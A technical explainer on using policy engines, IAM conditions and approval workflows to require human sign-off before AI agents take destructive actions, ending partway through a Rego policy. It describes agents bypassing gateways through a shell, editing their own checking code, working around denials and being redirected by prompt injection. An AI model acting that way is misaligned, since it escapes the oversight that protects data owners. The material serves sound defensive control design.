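# Policy engines and cloud IAM conditions for requiring human sign-off on AI agent actions

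## What a policy engine decides and where human sign-off fits

A policy engine is software that checks a description of a request against written rules and returns a decision. Companies have used these engines for years to decide which employee may open a file or which program may call another. They now also use policy engines for agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tool calls. Each tool call is a request to run a named operation with given arguments.

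Most mistaken tool calls do little harm, but a destructive action removes or overwrites something and can't easily be undone. An organisation may want sign-off for such actions, meaning a named person's approval before the action runs. Credentials alone do not provide this, because a credential that lets an agent read a database often lets it delete one too. AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, tells customers on its security blog to assume that an agent can use every permission it holds, whatever its intended task. The blog gives the examples of a cleanup agent that mistakes production data for temporary files, an agent studying storage costs that concludes a busy data set is unused, and an outsider who plants text that redirects the agent, which is called prompt injection. A human administrator with the same permissions would usually recognise production data and stop.

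### One tool call, from proposal to effect

Take a maintenance agent that sends a request to delete the production database `orders-prod` and to skip the final snapshot, the backup copy that the database service would otherwise make first. The organisation that owns the database has five demands:

1. The system recognises the action as destructive.
2. A person other than the requester approves it.
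3. The approval covers only this database and these arguments.
4. The approval expires after 30 minutes.
5. The approval works once.

"Requester" has to include whoever gave the agent its task. Otherwise that engineer could also approve the deletion, and the second demand would bar only the agent from approving it.

The model first outputs the call as text, giving the name of an operation and its arguments. Nothing has happened to the database yet. The agent's own code, the ordinary program around the model, then reads that text and acts on it. A check in this code has the most context, because it can use the conversation, the arguments and the agent's earlier calls. *Agentao* (2026), a design for such a program, puts a permission function at this point. However, an agent that can edit files or run commands on the same machine may be able to alter the code that checks it.

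Next the call usually goes to a tool server. Many agents find and call tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An organisation can place a gateway between the agent and the tool server to apply the organisation's rules to the calls that pass through. The gateway is a server that runs outside the agent's process, can serve many agents at once and still has access to the full arguments of each call. However, it can check only the calls that are routed through it. AWS points out that an agent with a command shell can contact cloud services directly, bypassing the MCP servers.

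The request then reaches the cloud platform, where IAM (identity and access management, the platform's system for deciding which identity may do what) checks it before the database service acts. This check is much harder to avoid because the shell command and the gateway's call both go through it. But IAM decides using only the identity, the operation, the resource and condition keys, which are named facts about the request. It doesn't receive the conversation, and the request can be the same whether or not anyone asked for the deletion.

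The last place for a check is the resource itself. Database services commonly offer deletion protection, a setting that blocks deletion until someone switches it off. The setting doesn't record who approved what, and an agent with permission to change it can turn it off before deleting the database.

### Decision and enforcement

Each of these places has a decision point, which computes whether the request may proceed, and an enforcement point, which blocks or passes the request based on that decision. One program can do both jobs, but separating them lets a single set of rules serve a gateway, a deployment pipeline and a dozen applications. Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source policy engine, is only a decision point. The enforcing program sends it structured data and receives a decision, but the engine cannot force that program to follow it.

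Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, give the exchange between the two points a standard form. The question has a subject, an action, a resource and, optionally, a context. For the running example it might read:

```json
{
  "subject":  {"type": "agent", "id": "maintenance-agent"},
  "action":   {"name": "delete_database",
               "properties": {"skip_final_snapshot": true}},
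  "resource": {"type": "database", "id": "orders-prod"},
  "context":  {"time": "2026-10-07T14:00:00Z"}
}
```

The answer has one required field, `decision`, whose value is true or false. A second, optional field can carry reasons or instructions.

Under default deny, the system refuses any request that no rule allows. The policy author may have to write this in. In Open Policy Agent, a rule that matches nothing yields "undefined", which is not the same as false, and a separate default line supplies the refusal. Failing closed means that the system also refuses a request when the check itself goes wrong. In the standard by Gazitt and colleagues, an error in evaluating one request returns false. If the decision point is unreachable, however, there is no decision at all, and only the enforcement point's own code can refuse the request. If a gateway lets calls through whenever its policy engine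 times out, an agent could still delete `orders-prod` during a network failure, even though the rules deny by default.

### Why the rule stands outside the model

A simpler alternative to a policy engine is to put a rule in the agent's prompt, such as "never delete a production database without approval." Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) object in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* that this relies on one fallible reasoner both to interpret the task and to enforce the limits on it. The same model also reads the tool results, so text planted there by an attacker can override the rule. They also cite earlier evaluations of tool calls to argue that a refusal in the model's text does not reliably predict whether the agent will take the forbidden action.

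The paper's experiment put a boundary outside the model, between the agent and simulated versions of two business applications, Jira and ServiceNow. A trial counted as a failure if protected data entered the agent's context, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change went through. Over 3,621 trials with four models, the failure rate in the main comparison fell from 57.6% for prompted agents without the boundary to 0.2% with it. The share of tasks that agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%, although completions that were both safe and useful rose. The authors work for Redpanda Data, which runs a production version of the system. The results are decent evidence for enforcement outside the model, but not direct evidence about sign-off, because the evaluation left out durable human approval.

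*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) studies an agent that manages files, which is closer to the deletion case. The prompt-based defences it tested worked for only some models, and attackers could bypass them. An external monitor rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, and in 1,350 trials it allowed no deletions outside the scope of the agent's token. Deterministic code should achieve this, and the paper presents the results as a check of correctness, not as evidence of general robustness. But in 31 of 42 trials of a different attack, the agent still deleted files within its permitted scope. The monitor could verify that the token was genuine and the file was in scope, but not that anyone wanted the file deleted, which a human approver can confirm.

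*ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for industrial maintenance agents, describes a deterministic policy outside the model as the dominant pattern of defence, and *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) treats the whole agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything. However, a monitor can enforce only the rules in its policy, as *Agenra* (2026), a language for such policies, acknowledges. If nobody has listed database deletion among the actions that need human sign-off, even a monitor that works correctly will let the agent delete a database without asking anyone.

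### Anderson's three requirements

The standard for judging such a monitor is more than fifty years old. The United States Air Force wanted computers that users with different security clearances could use at the same time. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported that defences against outsiders were well understood, but that existing systems could not contain a malicious user who already had legitimate access. An agent with working credentials is in much the same position as that user, even when nothing malicious is going on.

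Anderson proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any data, program or device against a list of what the user may do. He set three requirements for it.

- It must be tamper-proof. If someone can alter the mechanism, its verdicts are worth nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If the check does not apply to some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and have to meet the same requirements themselves.
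- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

He showed how a real system failed them. On a Honeywell computer of the time, a hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, then the monitor was 200,000 or 300,000 instructions long, far too many for anyone to verify.

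The requirements apply to AI agents with little difficulty. Being tamper-proof means that the agent cannot edit the rules or produce an approval. *Agenra* lets the agent call the execution interface but bars it from changing policy or issuing approvals. Being always invoked means that no route to the database, including the command shell, bypasses the check. The requirement that the check be small enough to verify weighs against using a second language model to judge the first, because no test of such a judge could be complete. The second model may still be useful as an extra filter, but the guarantee cannot depend on it.

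Anderson also listed the concept's assumptions, including positive identification of every user at all times. A rule that a second person must approve is only as reliable as the system's identification of that person.

### Making the answer "wait"

Anderson described permissions as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations in each cell. The table has no entry for "ask somebody first". Later systems kept this design. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal treatment of defences for agents, defines a monitor with two responses, Allowed and Denied, and the agent receives the response within the same step. Gazitt and colleagues also permit two values. Sign-off needs a third outcome because the right answer does not exist yet when the request is made. Somebody must first be found, read the request and decide.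 The OpenID Foundation (2026), which publishes the Authorization API, acknowledges that systems from different makers have so far had no shared way to answer "not yet" and to name what is still missing.

One remedy is to hold the call until a decision arrives. The permission function in *Agentao* has an outcome for this, PROMPT, alongside ALLOW and DENY. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the steps for an agent that acts by writing code. Before the code runs, the system scans it for calls to sensitive tools, pauses if it finds one, and resumes only after approval. Operators can also configure the approval to be automatic, so a pause in the log does not prove that a person reviewed the call.

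Millstone and colleagues specify a stricter hold at the boundary between agent and tool. A deferred call is stored there as a snapshot, and the agent receives only a pending status. If no trusted decision arrives before the snapshot expires, the call is denied. The decision must come through a channel that the agent can neither read nor forge, and it must bind to every part of the stored request that matters to policy. Approval only releases that request; it cannot rewrite the arguments or reverse a refusal by the data's owner. Their released prototype implements only part of this design, since it stores an incomplete snapshot and does not send the call on after approval.

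With a full hold on the `orders-prod` call, the system runs the same stored request that the approver read, so limiting the approval to those exact arguments takes little extra work. However, the system has to preserve the request through restarts, and the agent's connection may time out during the wait. Conditions may also change before approval. For example, a database that was idle at 2:00 may be taking orders by 2:20. A careful implementation would therefore evaluate the rules again before releasing the call.

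The other remedy is to deny the call and accept a retry that carries proof of approval. *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), a working group draft that extends the Authorization API, describes this sequence.

1. The decision point answers false and attaches a notice that the denial is "requestable", with an expiry time and material that ties the notice to this particular evaluation.
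2. The enforcement point submits a request for approval and gets back a task handle, an opaque identifier with which it can ask how the matter stands.
3. An engineer approves at 14:20. The result contains a reference to the approval and the time until which it holds, here 14:50.
4. The enforcement point asks the original question again and includes the reference. The decision point checks that the approval fits this request and is still in force, then evaluates everything afresh under current policy. It may still answer false.

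The approval is thus an input to the decision and never replaces it. Returning false for "not yet" is also safer, because an older gateway that does not understand the attached note will still refuse the deletion. Under the Authorization API, an enforcement point that does not understand the extra information in a true answer may reject it but does not have to. If the engine had answered true with a note to wait for approval, an older gateway could therefore have run the deletion at once.

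A system can follow the draft without meeting all five demands. The approver may be an automated process, and each deployment sets its own rules about who may approve. By default an approval covers the original subject, action, resource and relevant context, but context counts only where the decision point has declared it relevant. If an argument such as the skipped snapshot is passed in the context without being declared, it falls outside the approval's scope. McGuinness expects an approval typically to cover a class of later requests rather than just one, and sees an advantage in sparing a busy agent from having to ask repeatedly. That is sensible for reading documents but would be a serious weakness for `orders-prod`.

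Deny-and-retry works even with engines that can only return allow or deny. The human can take hours or days to approve, because another process can pick up the task handle later and no session has to stay open. The drawback is that the agent may try to get around the denial. In the OpenID Foundation's announcement of the draft, Nick Davis of the identity company Okta says that agents that hit a policy boundary today work around it "in increasingly complex ways". This is a vendor's claim in a press release, not a measurement, but it is a reason to tell the agent that approval is pending instead of returning only an error.

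An organisation can combine holding a call with deny-and-retry. A gateway can hold the agent's call while it goes through deny-and-retry with the policy engine behind it, so the agent makes one slow call and the engine only has to return true or false. Cloud IAM is less flexible because it evaluates each request as it arrives and can't hold one for approval, so sign-off has to begin with a denial. Approval then changes the permissions or the facts about the request that IAM evaluates on a second attempt.

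## Choosing which actions need a person

The first of the five demands on the `orders-prod` deletion is that the system recognises it as destructive. So someone must decide in advance which facts about a call mean it should run, wait for a person's approval or be refused.

### Names and verbs

The simplest rule is based on the tool's name. GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, a beta feature of the software development platform, sorts tools into read, write and delete. Administrators set each tool to Always Allow, Always Ask or Always Deny. Always Deny hides the tool from the agent. By default, read tools run without asking the user, while write and delete tools pause until the user approves.

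A tool named `delete_database` would fall under delete, so the agent would have to ask. But the defaults treat writing and deleting alike, so a user gets the same kind of approval card for a small edit as for an irreversible removal. The user working with the agent is also the one who approves, so the requirement for a second person isn't met. GitLab also describes two different fallbacks for an unconfigured tool. In one passage the default matrix applies, and in another the tool defaults to Always Allow, so an administrator should configure every destructive tool explicitly.

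Sorting tools by their verbs also often mislabels them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had three people label 120 tools from MCP servers by what they could do. Searching names and descriptions for action words reproduced the full set of labels for only 43.3% of the tools. A language model that also read each tool's input format reproduced it for 72.5%. In simulated bans on each kind of action, the model's labels still let through 14% of the tools the bans should have stopped. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the error rate on an ordinary set may be lower, but a person should still check which tools count as destructive.

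### Arguments, targets and running totals

Tool names fail completely for a general tool such as a command shell. These two calls use the same tool:

```
run_command("aws rds describe-db-instances")
run_command("aws rds delete-db-instance
             --db-instance-identifier orders-prod --skip-final-snapshot")
```

An agent can use the same `run_command` tool to list databases or to delete one without a final backup. A rule that checks only the tool's name either allows the deletion or requires a person to approve every listing, so the rule has to check the arguments too.

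A command's arguments don't always show what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`. Approving this routine-looking command allows any code in the script to run. It is better to remove the shell's database permissions and give the agent a separate deletion tool whose arguments a rule can check. A cloud IAM check can also catch the deletion, whichever script sent the request.

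The target matters as much as the command, since deleting a test copy of `orders-prod` may be routine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's coding agent, lists cases where agents got the target wrong. Some mistook shared resources for test ones, and an agent told to "cancel my job" picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The rule should therefore look up the target in the organisation's own inventory instead of relying on the agent's description. If the inventory doesn't list a database, the safe assumption is that it is in production.

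Reversibility can depend on one argument. The organisation can restore `orders-prod` after an outage if the agent leaves the final snapshot on, but skipping it may mean the data is gone. Reversibility can also depend on facts outside the call. The command `git reset --hard` throws away uncommitted work, which is harmless if there isn't any. Claude Code's automatic check now inspects the repository's state before evaluating such a command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

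Some harm is only visible across several calls. An agent that deletes customer records one at a time can empty a table without ever making a large request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler case. A user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so a check on that call alone finds nothing wrong. The paper's monitor tracks which data each file came from, and it caught 89.2% of 120 violations in a test. A running total, such as a count of deleted records, is simpler to implement, but it has to sit outside the agent, and all gateways have to update the same total.

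AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends combining fixed properties, such as the operation and the resource, with changing ones, such as how often the agent has made the request and at what time of day. Fixed logic should make the final classification, because planted text could persuade a language model that a request is low-risk. For the maintenance agent, the rule might be:

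- Hold any call that deletes a database, removes its backups or switches off its deletion protection, unless the inventory lists the database as a test copy.
- Hold any call that would take the agent past 100 deleted records in an hour.
- Hold any call whose target or effect the system can't determine.

The last line follows the advice in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* to pause ambiguous actions as well as high-risk ones. But if the agent never has a good reason to delete a production database, refusing that action is better than pausing it, because nobody has to review it.

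### Standing approvals

A standing approval lets a reviewer approve a pattern once, after which matching calls run without further approval. This suits routine work, but the reviewer approves future calls without seeing them. AWS advises limiting each standing approval to a specific command, argument shape or resource, and making it revocable. It warns customers never to issue "wildcard trust grants", which approve all future operations of a type whatever their arguments, because they remove human oversight from that whole type. For example, a standing approval to "delete databases" would cover `orders-prod`, while one limited to databases in the test account whose names begin with `tmp-` would not.

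People often grant broad permissions. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules covered an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most prompts with an automated check, suspends rules this broad but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run code formatters.

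### The review load

Every rule that holds calls for review takes a reviewer's time. Suppose agents make 1,000 calls a day, 10 of them harmful, and a rule holds 100 calls, including 9 of the harmful ones. At 2 minutes each, review takes 200 minutes a day. If the reviewer rejects 80% of the harmful calls that are held, they stop 7.2 on an average day. The other 2.8 run, including 1.8 that the reviewer approved and 1 that the rule never held.

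Let *N* be the number of calls and *p* the share that are harmful. The rule holds a share *s* of the harmful calls and a share *f* of the harmless ones for review. Each review takes *t* minutes, and the reviewer rejects a share *r* of the harmful calls they see.

```
calls held      = N × (p × s + (1 − p) × f)
review minutes  = t × calls held
harmful stopped = N × p × s × r
harmful run     = N × p × (1 − s × r)
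```

In the example, *s* is 0.9, *r* is 0.8 and *f* is about 0.092. Since *s* and *r* multiply, a weakness in either limits the control. Even with a perfect reviewer, 1 harmful call would run because the rule missed it, and with a perfect rule but the original reviewer, 2 would run.

If *r* is fixed, a rule that holds more harmful calls always stops more of them. But a reviewer with 500 requests probably won't read each one as carefully as a reviewer with 30. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) assumes that a reviewer catches every harmful call up to some number of reviews, after which their catch rate falls by 2 percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. The table applies that assumption to the example, with one reviewer who starts to miss harmful calls after 50 reviews and harmful calls spread evenly through the day.

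| Rule | Calls held | Harmful calls held | Review time | Harmful calls run, reviewer always rejects 80% | Harmful calls run, reviewer tires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower | 30 | 8 | 60 min | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Original | 100 | 9 | 200 min | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Wider | 500 | 10 | 1,000 min | 2.0 | 6.9 |

When the reviewer tires, the order reverses, and the widest rule goes from safest to most dangerous. Turan found the same pattern in simulations on 125 agent actions, where holding every action let more danger through than holding 64% to 72% of them. He adds that an attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious request among many harmless ones. His result follows from a decline he assumed and didn't measure on people, and his simulated reviewer starts the day perfect, which no real one does. Still, the narrower rule doesn't need a perfect reviewer. It is safer than the original if having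 fewer requests raises *r* from 80% to more than 90%.

An organisation could hire more reviewers, but the wider rule would occupy about two people for a full working day. If the organisation kept total review time at the original 200 minutes, reviewers would have 24 seconds for each request.

The formula also leaves out harmless calls that the reviewer rejects by mistake. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, participants rejected 8% to 14% of legitimate requests, depending on the interface. At those rates, a reviewer working under the original rule would block about 8 to 13 harmless calls a day.

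### How people answer approval prompts

Everything above depends on *r*, and the 80% was only an illustration. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it reported 97%. On their own, these figures are weak evidence of fatigue, though they are often taken as proof of it. In the worked example, even a perfect reviewer would approve 91% of the held calls, because 91 of the 100 are harmless.

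Planting a dangerous request and counting how many people reject it gives better evidence. Anthropic commissioned a coding study with 1,053 paid testers that replaced the text of one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. With *r* at 13.6%, the reviewer in the example would stop 1.2 harmful calls a day and 8.8 would run.

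Anthropic published these results to justify replacing prompts with its own automated check. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so the owner of `orders-prod` might well pay more attention. But the rate would have to be several times higher before a person could be the main protection.

Reviewers did much better in the study by Hossain and colleagues, which gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each. With only a short description of the action, they approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. This fell to 43.3% when they saw the exact arguments, to 32.5% with the user's original instructions and a full log, and to 24.2% with a summary of the combined consequences, although the difference between the last two rates could be due to chance. Median decision times ranged from 16 to 39 seconds. These reviewers had no other work to do, and half of their requests were unsafe,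 whereas a real reviewer may go weeks without seeing a harmful one. The study's conditions probably explain much of the difference from Anthropic's testers.

Many people turn off approval prompts when they appear constantly. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 reports involved users who had approved all actions automatically. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests and found that 20.6% approve by default and 33.6% have become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reviewing defeats the point of being faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

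The usual reply is that these people see too many prompts about things that don't matter, and that a narrow rule would keep approval meaningful. Some evidence supports this. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more closely, though people may overstate their own care. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, against 3% of individual permission requests. So people don't approve everything by reflex, but they may reject a plan only because they want the work done differently.

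Yan's user study shows that cutting the number of approval prompts isn't enough by itself to make people block excessive actions. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. Participants who reviewed every action individually blocked 59.6% of the 7. Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but its block rate was about 20 percentage points lower. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions that reached them. When the assistant asked to permanently delete an old work timesheet, 17 of 29 people in this group agreed, compared with 12 of 34 in the group that reviewed every action. The groups differed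 in several ways, so the study doesn't show that fewer prompts make people careless.

None of these studies tested the arrangement `orders-prod` needs, in which a second person, who didn't set the task, reviews a few production deletions a month. There is a strong case that people approve by reflex when frequent prompts interrupt their other work. It is plausible but unproven that a separate reviewer who gets rare requests would consider them more carefully.

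Automated review is the main alternative to human sign-off. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and review by a language model that they could neither inspect nor control. Anthropic's review model blocked 89% of the planted commands, and the human testers caught only 6 that it had allowed. But in an earlier test on 52 real cases of Claude Code overstepping its instructions, the model let through 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. Human sign-off is meant to settle whether the user agrees, and Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

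An organisation can measure *r* for its own reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to check whether people still catch them. For database deletions, the organisation could occasionally send reviewers a request to delete a decoy database that can be lost harmlessly. If they approve 8 out of 20 of these requests, *r* is about 0.6, and the original rule would stop 5.4 harmful calls a day instead of 7.2.

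## Writing a sign-off rule in Open Policy Agent

The maintenance agent's hold rules are still in English. To enforce them, the organisation has to write them in a language that a policy engine can evaluate. Open Policy Agent (OPA) has its own language, Rego.

The software company Styra created OPA, which is now a project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a host of open-source infrastructure software. According to CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces Open Policy Agent Graduation* (2021), organisations then used OPA mostly to check configurations and API requests, so checking an agent's tool calls is a newer use of an established engine. OPA's creators and many of their Styra colleagues joined Apple in August 2025 (Open Policy Agent, 2025), but the project remains with CNCF.

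### How OPA reaches a decision

A program requests a decision from OPA by sending it a JSON document, which is available to the rules as `input`. OPA can also store JSON under the name `data`, such as an inventory of the organisation's databases. It evaluates the rules against both and returns the result, which can be any JSON value. A rule can therefore return "requires-approval" instead of true or false, so a hold needs no special support from the engine. But OPA only returns that value, and the program that requested the decision has to wait for the approval.

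This rule recognises a test copy:

```rego
test_copy if {
    input.tool.name == "delete_database"
    data.inventory[input.args.database].environment == "test"
}
```

Every line in the braces must be true for the rule to match. Rules that share a name work as alternatives. If a line refers to something that doesn't exist, the line is undefined and the rule doesn't match.

This treatment of missing values can defeat a sign-off rule. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* warns that even a "not equal" comparison is undefined when one side is missing. These two rules look equivalent:

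```rego
hold if data.inventory[input.args.database].environment != "test"

hold if not test_copy
```

If the agent asks to delete a production database that nobody has added to the inventory, the first rule doesn't match because the inventory lists no environment for it, so the call isn't held. The second rule does match, and holds the call, because OPA can't establish that the database is a test copy.

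A missing input field can also make a rule that uses `not` fail. For example, a rule might contain `not is_test(input.args.database)`, where `is_test` is a function that looks up the database. By default, OPA fetches `input.args.database` before it applies the `not`, so if the call names no database, the fetch fails and so does the whole rule. OPA 1.17 added an optional line, `import future.keywords.not`, that makes the `not` succeed in this case. The Open Policy Agent project recommends it for every policy that uses `not`.

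By default, OPA also treats errors in its built-in functions as undefined. If a deny rule tries to parse a malformed date, the rule doesn't apply and OPA reports no error. Callers can set OPA to stop with an error instead, except when they run the policy as WebAssembly, a portable compiled format. It is safer to write each hold rule so that it matches unless the policy's checks confirm that the call is harmless.

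### Connecting OPA to an agent

AI SDK's *Policy-Based Tool Approvals* describes a ready-made connection between OPA and an agent. The AI SDK is a TypeScript toolkit for building agents, and its OPA package consults the policy before the agent's program runs a tool. For the running example, the package would send OPA something like this:

```json
{
  "tool": {"name": "delete_database"},
  "args": {"database": "orders-prod", "skip_final_snapshot": true},
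  "messages": [],
  "runtimeContext": {"requester": "maria", "deleted_last_hour": 12}
}
```

In practice, the `messages` list would contain the conversation and tool calls so far. The application fills in `runtimeContext`, here with the engineer who set the task and a count of recently deleted records. The policy returns one of four outcomes, optionally with a reason.

| Outcome from the policy | What the AI SDK does |
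|---|---|
| `allow` | Runs the tool |
| `deny` | Gives the model a refusal and the reason |
| `requires-approval` | Pauses the run until a person answers |
| `not-applicable` | Runs the tool |

For `requires-approval`, the SDK emits an approval request and waits for a matching response. The application has to show the request to a reviewer and return their answer. The reviewer sees the policy's reason, so it should explain why the call needs review.

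Rule authors need to choose the outcome carefully, because the reason doesn't affect what happens. One sample rule in the package denies `git push`, the command that uploads code changes, with the reason "pushes require human review". The model receives that text, but nobody is sent a review request.

Because the input includes `messages`, a rule can depend on earlier calls. The AI SDK suggests requiring approval after a set number of writes, or denying a second irreversible action in the same conversation. But `messages` covers only one run, so the hourly limit still needs a separate running total. If an agent deletes 60 records in each of two runs within an hour, it has deleted 120, but neither run's history reaches 100.

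A rule also shouldn't search `messages` for evidence of approval, because the model or an attacker could have written a sentence such as "Maria approved this".

The package can evaluate the policy on a separate OPA server or inside the application, using a copy compiled to WebAssembly. The compiled copy avoids the one network round trip per decision that a server requires, but changing the rules means rebuilding and reloading it. With a server, several applications can share the rules, and OPA can log every evaluation.

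The server can also run on a machine the agent can't write to. For destructive actions, this is an advantage because it protects the rules, though not the code in the agent's program that enforces them. Since version 1.0, an OPA server accepts connections only from its own machine by default, so an administrator has to allow connections from other machines.

### When the policy gives no answer

If the OPA server is unreachable or the compiled policy crashes, the package denies the call and gives the error as the reason. The rest of the run continues.

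A call that matches no rule gets the opposite treatment. The package converts the missing answer to `not-applicable`, and the SDK runs the tool. If the policy has rules for `delete_database` but none for `delete_backups`, the agent can remove every backup without asking. The author can prevent this with one line:

```rego
default decision := {"decision": "deny", "reason": "no rule covers this call"}
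```

The package also has a wrapper for tools that the agent discovers while running, such as those on an MCP server. By default, if the policy doesn't match a tool, the wrapper sends that tool to a person. This doesn't happen if the policy includes the line above, because the policy then always returns an answer. Putting the default in the policy is still safer, since it applies even if a developer forgets the wrapper.

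The most dangerous default is in `optionalOpaPolicy`, a variant that allows every call when the application has loaded no policy. The SDK's documentation describes this as useful for local development. The sample code reads the policy file's location from an environment variable. If that variable is missing in production, the agent runs with no approval checks and no error. If the variable points to a missing file, the sample code fails at startup, which is much better. An agent that can reach `orders-prod` should use the ordinary `opaPolicy` and should not start without its rules.

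Shadow mode, which lets an organisation try out a policy before enforcing it, carries a similar risk. The package evaluates each call and reports what the policy would have done, but returns an approval to the SDK every time. The AI SDK documentation recommends running shadow mode in the real environment until the reports contain only the denials and holds that the organisation wants. The number of would-be holds per day also gives a first estimate of the review load. But shadow mode wouldn't stop the agent from deleting `orders-prod` during the trial. The organisation should first remove the agent's permission to delete production databases, or keep another check in force.

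The switch that ends the trial is also worth testing. The sample code enforces the policy only if an environment variable is set to exactly `true`, so setting it to `True` or `1` leaves the policy in shadow mode.

### Sample rules that no longer compile

A developer who copies the package's sample rules into a current version of OPA will get an error. The samples put a rule's conditions straight after its result:

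```rego
decision := {"decision": "allow"} {
    input.tool.name == "git"
}
```

Since OPA 1.0, a rule must have the keyword `if` before the opening brace of its conditions. Open Policy Agent's *Upgrading to v1.0* lists leaving it out as a compile error, and the sample test in the AI SDK's documentation contains this error. HashiCorp's support article *OPA Policy Evaluations Fail With Errors* gives the resulting message as "`if` keyword is required before rule body".

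The command `opa fmt --write --v0-v1` rewrites old rules in the new form. OPA also has a compatibility mode that accepts the old syntax, but there is no reason to use it for a new policy.

### When two rules disagree

Correcting the syntax leaves a less obvious problem. Suppose the organisation writes two hold rules for database deletions, each with a reason for the reviewer:

```rego
decision := {"decision": "requires-approval",
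             "reason": "not a test copy"} if {
    input.tool.name == "delete_database"
    not test_copy
}

decision := {"decision": "requires-approval",
             "reason": "skips the final snapshot"} if {
    input.tool.name == "delete_database"
    input.args.skip_final_snapshot == true
}
```

The request to delete `orders-prod` matches both. Both return a hold but give different reasons, so the results are different JSON values. OPA stops with an error because a rule of this kind can have only one value. The AI SDK's package should treat this as a failure of the policy engine and deny the call, so no reviewer would see the request.

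Open Policy Agent's *eval_conflict_error* notes that a policy with such a mistake can work for months or years before an input matches both rules. Here, every request to delete a production database with a final snapshot would go to a reviewer as intended.

The Open Policy Agent project advises making the conditions mutually exclusive, for example by adding "and the call keeps its final snapshot" to the first rule. That works for two rules, but with twenty, whoever adds a rule has to check it against all the others, some of which may belong to another team.

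Rego also has an `else` keyword, which tries rules in order and stops at the first match. This removes the error but makes the result depend on the order of the rules. *Agentao* handles most of its rules this way. Its runtime first applies certain denials that no later rule can override, then returns the outcome of the first remaining rule that matches. If an administrator puts "allow all maintenance tools" above "ask before deleting a production database", the second rule never takes effect for a maintenance tool. Someone reading the policy could easily believe that the hold works, because the rule is still there.

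### The most restrictive outcome wins

A better method is to collect the outcomes of all matching rules and apply the most restrictive. Deny beats hold, and hold beats allow. To write this as a minimum, put the outcomes in order and let *M*(*x*) be the set of outcomes from every rule that matches call *x*:

```
deny < hold < allow

decision(x) = min M(x)    if at least one rule matches
decision(x) = deny        if no rule matches
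```

Suppose three rules match a call, and they return allow, hold and deny. Taking them in that order gives

```
min(min(allow, hold), deny) = min(hold, deny)  = deny
```

and taking them in reverse gives

```
min(min(deny, hold), allow) = min(deny, allow) = deny
```

Under a first-match-wins rule, the first order would have allowed the call. The minimum is the same in any order, because min(*a*, *b*) equals min(*b*, *a*) and the grouping doesn't matter.

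The method also makes changes easier to review. If a rule already matches a call and someone adds another matching rule with outcome *o*, the new decision is min(*old decision*, *o*), which can't be more permissive than the old one. A new rule can loosen the policy only for calls that no rule covered before. Reviewers can therefore focus on new permissions for uncovered calls and on edits that remove or narrow an existing hold or denial.

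The drawback is that nobody can override a hold by adding an exception elsewhere. If a hold rule catches test databases by mistake, its author has to change that rule's conditions. One team's careless denial can also block everyone else's work. This strictness may be annoying for routine tools, but it suits database deletion.

### The complete policy

Rego suits this method because rules can add members to a shared set. A rule that uses `contains` adds one value, and OPA takes the union of the values from all matching rules, so rules that return different outcomes no longer conflict.

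The policy below covers the database and record limits chosen for the maintenance agent. It adds one outright denial for databases that the inventory marks `must_keep` because the company is legally required to keep them.

```rego
package agent.call

import future.keywords.not

# The order of the outcomes
deny := 0
hold := 1
allow := 2

read_tools := {"list_databases", "describe_database"}

removal_tools := {
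    "delete_database",
    "delete_backups",
    "disable_deletion_protection",
}

# Facts about the call
database := data.inventory[input.args.database]

test_copy if database.environment == "test"

within_limit if {
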